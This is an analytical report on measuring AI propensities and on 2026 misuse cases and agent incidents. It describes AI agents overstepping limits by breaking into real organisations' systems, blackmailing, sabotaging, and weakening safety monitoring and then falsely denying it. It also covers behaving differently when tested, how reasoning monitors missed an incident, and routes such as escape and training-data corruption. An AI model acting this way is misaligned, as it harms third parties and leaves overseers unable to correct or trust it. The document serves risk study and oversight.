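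P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of an ideal band. A sets the highest possible chance of success to 1, and the researchers also make the curves steeper when the band is narrow. For a band from −2 to 4 and a starting slope of 1, success is certain in the middle, about 50% likely at either limit, and about 6% likely two units outside. If there is no upper limit, the formula becomes the one for ability.

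The width of the band depends on the task. Suppose a model likes red and has to choose between a red pot with $100 and a blue pot with more money. If the blue pot has $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If it has $200, the model can have a much stronger preference and still choose correctly.

The researchers pushed six families of models towards one extreme or the other on four tendencies: colour preference, attitude to risk, sociability and readiness to answer questions beyond their knowledge. A tendency measured on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and ability and tendency together predicted it better than either alone. These tendencies are harmless and the questions were easy, so the method might not work as well for sabotage. The results still support measuring both ability and tendency instead of guessing one from the other.

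### Why asking a model isn't enough

An easier way to study what a model tends to do is to describe a situation and ask it what it would do, as Thorstad did with GPT-4o. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that such answers poorly predict how the same model behaves as an agent, when software lets it use tools and act over many steps.

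In one example questionnaire, a model reads that its company will replace it tomorrow and is asked whether it would secretly copy itself. A real agent would get neither this summary nor a yes-or-no choice. It might find the news in one email among others about lunch plans, a fire safety policy and jokes about a rival company. It would also have many more ways to act, and each action would change what it saw next. Relying on questionnaires also means assuming that models can accurately report what they would do.

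*PropensityBench* points the same way, since it found a stark gap between what models said about safety rules and what they did. The blackmail study does too, if Anthropic is right that safety training on conversations hadn't prepared its models for using tools. But how models behave in conversation and how they behave with tools aren't completely unconnected. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, training on conversations about ethical dilemmas improved behaviour in scenarios with tools, even though the conversations involved none. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and treat the question as open.

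Their argument applies to reassuring answers as well as shocking ones. An agent's answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence of whether it is safe or dangerous, even if all of them are good.

### Rare behaviour and models that recognise tests

Researchers who report a single alarming transcript can answer the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that rare behaviour matters in a system that runs constantly. Ten of the models in the sabotage scenario showed no secret interference in a combined 200 runs. By the rule of three, that is compatible with an average rate as high as 1.5% there. Even a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean about ten cases a day if models did a million similar tasks daily. Copies of a model also share its weaknesses, so one unusual message could cause many of them to fail in the same way.

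Summerfield and colleagues respond that a single example could still be an accident. A tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and we can only find out which by watching them repeatedly. This seems right, and it is a reason to do more runs rather than ignore the first example. Some of the behaviour has already appeared outside experiments. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) describes coding agents that got around guardrails and deleted important files.

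A model may behave differently when it detects a test. In the original blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. If this pattern holds more widely, tests make models look safer than they are.

But recognising a test could also make a model behave worse, if it treats the scenario as fiction in which it should play the villain. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the worst saboteur in Lynch and colleagues' study, also wrote most often that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned this and in 4 of the other 8, which is too small a difference to mean much. We therefore can't correct the results by assuming that models behave worse, or better, in real use than in tests.

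### How Anthropic uses propensity in its Risk Report

In the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic made propensity an explicit part of its case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotage. The company described eight ways in which this could happen. For each one, it graded several reasons for reassurance as weak, moderate or strong, including the model's lack of propensity and the monitoring around it:

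| Route to catastrophe | Harmful actions needed | Lack of propensity | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor work on safety research | Many, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hidden flaws in code that help later models | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting later models' training data | Some, moderately complex | Strong | Moderate |
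| Escaping to outside computers | Few, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Running unsupervised on Anthropic's computers | Some, complex | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distorting government decisions | Many, moderately complex | Strong | Weak |

Lack of propensity is never graded weak in this table. It tends to be strong where a catastrophe would take many harmful actions, because tests would probably have revealed a model that acted on a bad goal that often. It is only moderate where a few well-chosen actions would be enough, because those could come from a rare lapse in a situation nobody had tested. For deliberately poor research and distorted government decisions, monitoring is weak and Anthropic relies heavily on lack of propensity.

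Anthropic's evidence about Opus 4.6 includes simulated scenarios, records of real use, experience with similar earlier models and studies of the model's internal workings. The company also practised on models it had deliberately trained to misbehave. Its methods caught most of them, but those models were weaker than Opus 4.6. Anthropic admits that the assessment is incomplete. A separate test, in which the model ran a simulated business, turned up mildly worrying behaviour that the company hadn't expected from the main assessment.

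The case also depends on the model's limited ability to hide what it is doing. When Anthropic told Opus 4.6 to complete a hidden task while appearing to work on something else, the model succeeded only 18% of the time under monitoring. Anthropic infers from this that the model couldn't have hidden bad goals throughout its tests.

Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence that a model is harmless if the model is capable enough to hide a dangerous goal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous goal, and that a harmless model always passes the tests. By Bayes' rule, if a dangerous model would pass only 5% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of a dangerous goal to about 0.6%. If it could hide its goal well enough to pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%. Greater capability can therefore make a threat model more worrying without making dangerous goals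 any more common.

This is one reason Anthropic limits the finding to the model it assessed. The company says its argument can't show that future models will be safe, and that even a little extra training can change a model's behavior. It wants a fresh check of nearly every new version before wide use. A large improvement in reasoning, or a new method that halved the model's failures at hidden tasks, would also put the conclusion in doubt.

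Two months later, Anthropic's findings for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, were less reassuring. The April assessment reported a "willingness to perform misaligned actions" to complete difficult tasks, and rare cases in which earlier versions of the model had actively hidden what they were doing. Anthropic still didn't think this significantly raised the risk of seriously harmful actions. By August, according to OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), the company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk, citing recent cybersecurity incidents involving its own models.

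## Recorded misuse of AI and incidents with AI agents

AI companies can watch much of what people do with the models they host. Since 2024 several of them have published cases of misuse, which are among the best public evidence of what Goldstein and Sastry call observed use. In 2026 they also reported that their AI agents had broken into the systems of real organisations without anyone asking them to.

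### What people have used Claude for

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and covert distillation, in which rival labs secretly train their own models on Claude's answers. Those responsible included suspected state-backed groups, criminals, spyware companies, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals.

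Many of the people who misused AI clearly meant to do harm. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money to keep it private, took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company. A Chinese app studio ran more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human, and at least 25,000 people talked to them in two weeks. Weapons developers in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and then test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours they asked Claude why.

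But the aim was often impossible to see from a single conversation. The dating personas ran on instructions that looked like ordinary roleplay. A Russian buyer who was evading European trade controls asked for price quotes and lists of suppliers, as any purchasing clerk might. An investigator has to look at many conversations together to recognise operations like these.

### Five biological research projects

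Anthropic's five biological cases are harder to judge. The users were working scientists, and the company doesn't assert that any of them intended harm.

| Research | What Claude helped with | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Altering a mosquito-borne virus, with work planned at a military institute | A grant application, and later the editing of research documents | Blocked the application, but a reseller began sending refused requests to other models |
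| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Study design and data analysis over several weeks | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | An entire grant application, in about an hour | Allowed it, since the stated focus was on weakening the virus |
| Venom molecules, with painkillers as a stated goal | A database and design software | Allowed most of it |
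| Redesigned toxins, for a national research programme | Research and quarterly progress reports | Allowed most of it |

All five projects were dual-use, meaning that their results could be used for medicine or for weapons. For example, research on how bird flu adapts to mammals could help doctors recognise a dangerous natural strain early, or help someone create a dangerous strain.

The scientists reached Claude through resellers or disguised connections, but this is little evidence of a hostile aim. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in the regions concerned, so a scientist there who wanted help with a vaccine would have had to do the same.

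The scientist in the fifth case also told Claude to keep the identities of the toxins vague in progress reports. This is better evidence, because most researchers have no reason to ask for that, but the scientist could have been protecting unpublished results or following secrecy rules. Suppose 1 in 1,000 such projects serves a weapons programme, and scientists on those projects are ten times as likely as others to make this request. The request would then raise the chance that the project serves a weapons programme from 0.1% to about 1%. Both inputs are invented, and nobody has good numbers for either.

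Even a scientist's honest account of their intentions might not reveal what their work is for. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation that hid a germ weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive work. The people who ran the programme intended to make weapons, but a company that could read every message from a junior virologist might still have missed that.

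Anthropic argues that users who talk openly about causing harm are usually unsophisticated, because skilled ones present their work as ordinary science. This is probably right, but it is risky as a principle, because if harmful statements are a warning sign and innocent ones suggest skilled concealment, nothing a scientist says can clear them. Team B reasoned this way when it treated the lack of evidence for a Soviet submarine detector as a sign that one might exist in secret.

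Anthropic mostly avoids treating capability as intent. It takes the cases as evidence that state-linked scientists persistently get around its controls to use Claude for dual-use research, but says they don't show that an attack is imminent. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

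Anthropic banned the scientists in the last two cases for using Claude from an unsupported region, which required no judgment about their aims. In the longer term, it wants to offer its strongest biological capabilities only to trusted users, because a classifier can't reliably detect intent from a technical request. Checking users' identities and employers should work better, but it would still fail against an attacker with credentials as good as those of Bruce Ivins, the main suspect in the anthrax letters.

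### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of them (560) had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Anthropic takes this as a sign that attackers are using AI in later and more complex stages of their operations.

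Some of the rise may come from better detection, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. They also selected accounts that had enough detail about what the users did, and the amount of detail could have changed during the year. Without the total number of attackers in each period, a selected subset of banned accounts can't establish their conclusion that more attackers are using AI, though it may well be true.

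Guru and colleagues add up scores for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact, whereas Singer's formula multiplies capability by intent. They give the example of a beginner who accidentally produces a working attack tool while experimenting. Multiplication would give this case a risk of zero because the beginner has no harmful aim, even though someone should review it.

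Adding scores makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate first, but it would forecast attacks poorly, because an actor with great ability and no wish to attack could outscore a clumsy one who is about to. Guru and colleagues state that their scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed, but a reader who sees only "56% medium risk or higher" could easily think they do.

Other companies' reports from 2025 were less alarming. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that attackers were mainly using AI to speed up familiar methods. Google's threat analysts had reported much the same about Gemini in January 2025, but by November they had found malware that queried a language model while running. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing lone operators who ran campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier.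 The change in tone could be due to better models or a different choice of cases.

### What company reports can't tell us

Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, so they aren't typical of misuse. It also doesn't give a total number of users to compare them with. If 1 million people used Claude while Anthropic was banning the 832 accounts, there would be about 1 ban per 1,200 users, and if 100 million did, about 1 per 120,000. Neither figure would be a base rate for misuse, because the 832 are only some of the accounts Anthropic banned, one person can hold many accounts, and nobody knows how many attackers went unnoticed.

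Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in the September report involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's strongest models. This could mean the safeguards on those models work. The bird flu researcher, for instance, did the work on much weaker models because classifiers blocked it on the better ones. But Anthropic restricted access to Mythos and released Fable to the public only in June 2026, so few attackers had much time with either. Other attackers may have found the cheaper models good enough.

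The near-absence of the strongest models from these cases is therefore poor evidence that people don't want to misuse them. It is also incomplete evidence that safeguards prevent harm, because some users turned to other tools. The reseller in the first biological case built a system to send refused requests to more permissive models. The Yemeni group had already built simulation tools that didn't depend on Claude, and a Chinese weapons researcher was running another model on an internal network. No company can see what people do with a model they run on their own computers.

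Interviews can fill some of these gaps. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram said they began using AI years ago, and that the group used it in combat as well as for daily tasks. According to dexteringram's *The Handler Was the App*, her study draws on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and a rival faction. The sample is too small to show how common AI use is among terrorists, but the accounts make it hard to argue that terrorists ignore AI.

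Boko Haram used AI to make its existing methods of fighting more effective. This fits the argument of *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* that terrorists favour cheap and reliable technology, while many of the threats analysts expect from AI remain hypothetical. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

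ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports a test in which investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got workable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Like the uplift trials, the test doesn't measure how many people would attempt an attack.

### The election deepfakes of 2024

One prediction of mass misuse can now be checked. Before the many national elections of 2024, commentators warned that deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio and video) would deceive voters on a huge scale. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk for the next two years, partly because of AI and the coming elections.

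Some people have used AI's ability to imitate voices to mislead voters. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. A political consultant had commissioned the call.

The flood of election deepfakes didn't arrive, though. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found no deceptive intent in half of its cases. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. Kapoor and Narayanan also judged that people could have produced the deceptive half cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found 16 AI fakes that went viral during Britain's general election and 11 during the European and French elections. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election,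 political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated around the major elections of 2024.

People who wanted to mislead voters already had plenty of ways to do it, such as putting a false caption on a real photograph, so a better tool for making fakes didn't meet a need. Similarly, extra exploit code hasn't so far led criminals to attack more software flaws. The hard part of spreading political lies seems to be getting people to see and believe them. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that five covert influence operations had used its models, and that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result.

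This is good evidence that the predicted flood of deepfakes did not happen, but weaker evidence that deepfakes did no harm. Counts of viral fakes leave out those shared in private messages. A small effect on a close election or a gradual loss of trust in genuine recordings would be nearly impossible to detect.

AI video has also become cheaper and more convincing since 2024, but the evidence from the 2026 US midterms is mostly about chatbots giving voters wrong information. NPR reported in November that a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 14% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. A wrong deadline from a chatbot can keep someone from voting even if nobody intended it. These findings don't show whether deepfakes had more effect in 2026 than in 2024.

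### Claude models that attacked real systems

The agent incidents of 2026 were much more serious examples of harm without a harmful aim. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published that September, examines those three cases in depth and adds a fourth.

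In all four cases, the model was doing a hacking exercise in which it had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's machine. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that the public versions have.

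| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, then used credentials from one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties | Decided that it was on a copy of the entire internet, then recognised its mistake and stopped |
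| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like the fictional target's, copying user data and deleting records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic hasn't yet studied this in depth |

In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, admitting that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had since rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, changing the evidence it saw about whether the internet was real. Stronger signs that it was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence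 was unambiguous.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and to recklessness in pursuing a task. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination with other agents and no attempts to hide evidence.

Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. This is a little worrying because it suggests that the model's account of its conduct depends on who it expects to read it. Anthropic has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access for an independent investigation.

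### Other companies' agents

*Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems during the year. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and the Indian Express reported in September that Gemini had done the same to three companies.

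The UK's AI Security Institute also had an incident during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions. This case is important because an accidental internet connection can't explain it. Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) adds that agents in the Institute's tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models created fake online personas to gain improper access to real people and companies.

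OpenAI has published the most cases. Fortune counted 19 by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June. In June, one of its agents breached an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance system, and the government didn't learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister thought the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

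On 20 October, OpenAI described two other cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. Anthropic's four incidents involved no concealment, but the false denial shows that this isn't true of every agent.

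### Harm without an aim to harm

An AI system can cause harm without intending to, as a drunk driver can, so it is more useful to ask about its propensities than about its intent. Someone who assumed that a system without intent is safe would have expected none of these breaches, and Singer's formula would have given a threat of zero.

A monitor that checks a model's written reasoning for bad intentions can miss a reckless model. Anthropic tested new monitors that read this reasoning after the fact. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's talk of a simulation as evidence that nobody was getting hurt. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

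The incidents are also evidence against assuming that a model will attack because it can. Anthropic found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Those three incidents involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe. The rate among models with both the ability and the opportunity to attack could be much higher, because most of the 141,000 runs may not have combined an open connection with a task the model couldn't finish properly.

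When Anthropic recreated such a situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, a later version of Mythos 5, did so about 30% of the time. Mythos 5.1 had presumably not become worse at hacking, so the drop must come mostly from a change in what the model tends to do. Circumstances also mattered, since Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

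Neither percentage applies to ordinary use. The models had been told to hack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely without such instructions. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this case. However, Anthropic's checks before release didn't reveal how badly Mythos 5 would behave, because they had never included a hacking exercise with mixed evidence about whether it was real and no permitted solution.

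Investigators who trace hackers will also have to change their methods. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) explains that they normally map an adversary's contacts and infer intent from ideology or motive. An AI agent has no comparable network of associates, and whatever serves as its intent comes from training that outsiders may be unable to inspect. The agent could also gather resources in hours, while a human campaign would take weeks.

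### Predictions about the first major attack

A record of past misuse can't show whether a much larger attack is coming. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major terrorist attack using AI may happen, whether by cyber, biological or chemical means. The researchers want to help prevent such an attack, or at least improve the debate after one.

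Stephen Casper told Pazzanese that "major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These are close to the thresholds in California's SB 53. He expects the attackers to use either a poorly safeguarded closed model, which people can access only through its developer, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

The recorded misuse fits this prediction fairly well, since users blocked by Anthropic's classifiers moved to weaker or more permissive models. But nearly every model is either closed or open-weight, so the prediction depends heavily on the words "poorly safeguarded". If attackers got past the safeguards of a model that everyone had considered well protected, people could decide afterwards that those safeguards had been poor. Herley's remedy for unfalsifiable security claims would be to list in advance the models whose safeguards count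 as good.

"AI-enabled" needs a similar rule. A bombing should count if the bomber couldn't have built the device without a chatbot, but not if the bomber only used one to translate a manifesto. Many cases will fall in between, and investigators would have to estimate uplift for a single attack with no control group.

The first major attack would provide evidence about current threat models. In setting thresholds for known biological and chemical weapons, the companies assume that a lack of expertise holds back people who already want to use these weapons. An attack by novices who succeeded because of a model's help would support that assumption. An attack by a trained microbiologist would suggest that the companies had focused on the wrong people. An attack using a model well below the thresholds would suggest that the thresholds were too high.

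We can't infer whether an attack will happen from predictions about how it would happen. Ten years without a major attack wouldn't count for or against a prediction about which model the attackers will use. To test forecasts of whether an attack will happen, we need probabilities with dates, like those in Senator Lugar's survey.

The nine predictions cover only three kinds of attack. If a group planned a bombing with a chatbot's help and killed 60 people, the attack would pass Casper's threshold for harm but wouldn't be one of those three kinds. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI labs should treat conventional attacks as seriously as CBRN ones, and Boko Haram's use of AI supports this.

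A reckless agent could also do more than $1 billion of damage while trying to finish a task. That wouldn't count as terrorism, so it wouldn't test the Belfer predictions either. However, agents in 2026 have already broken into real systems, while no terrorist is known to have used AI to cause harm on that scale.
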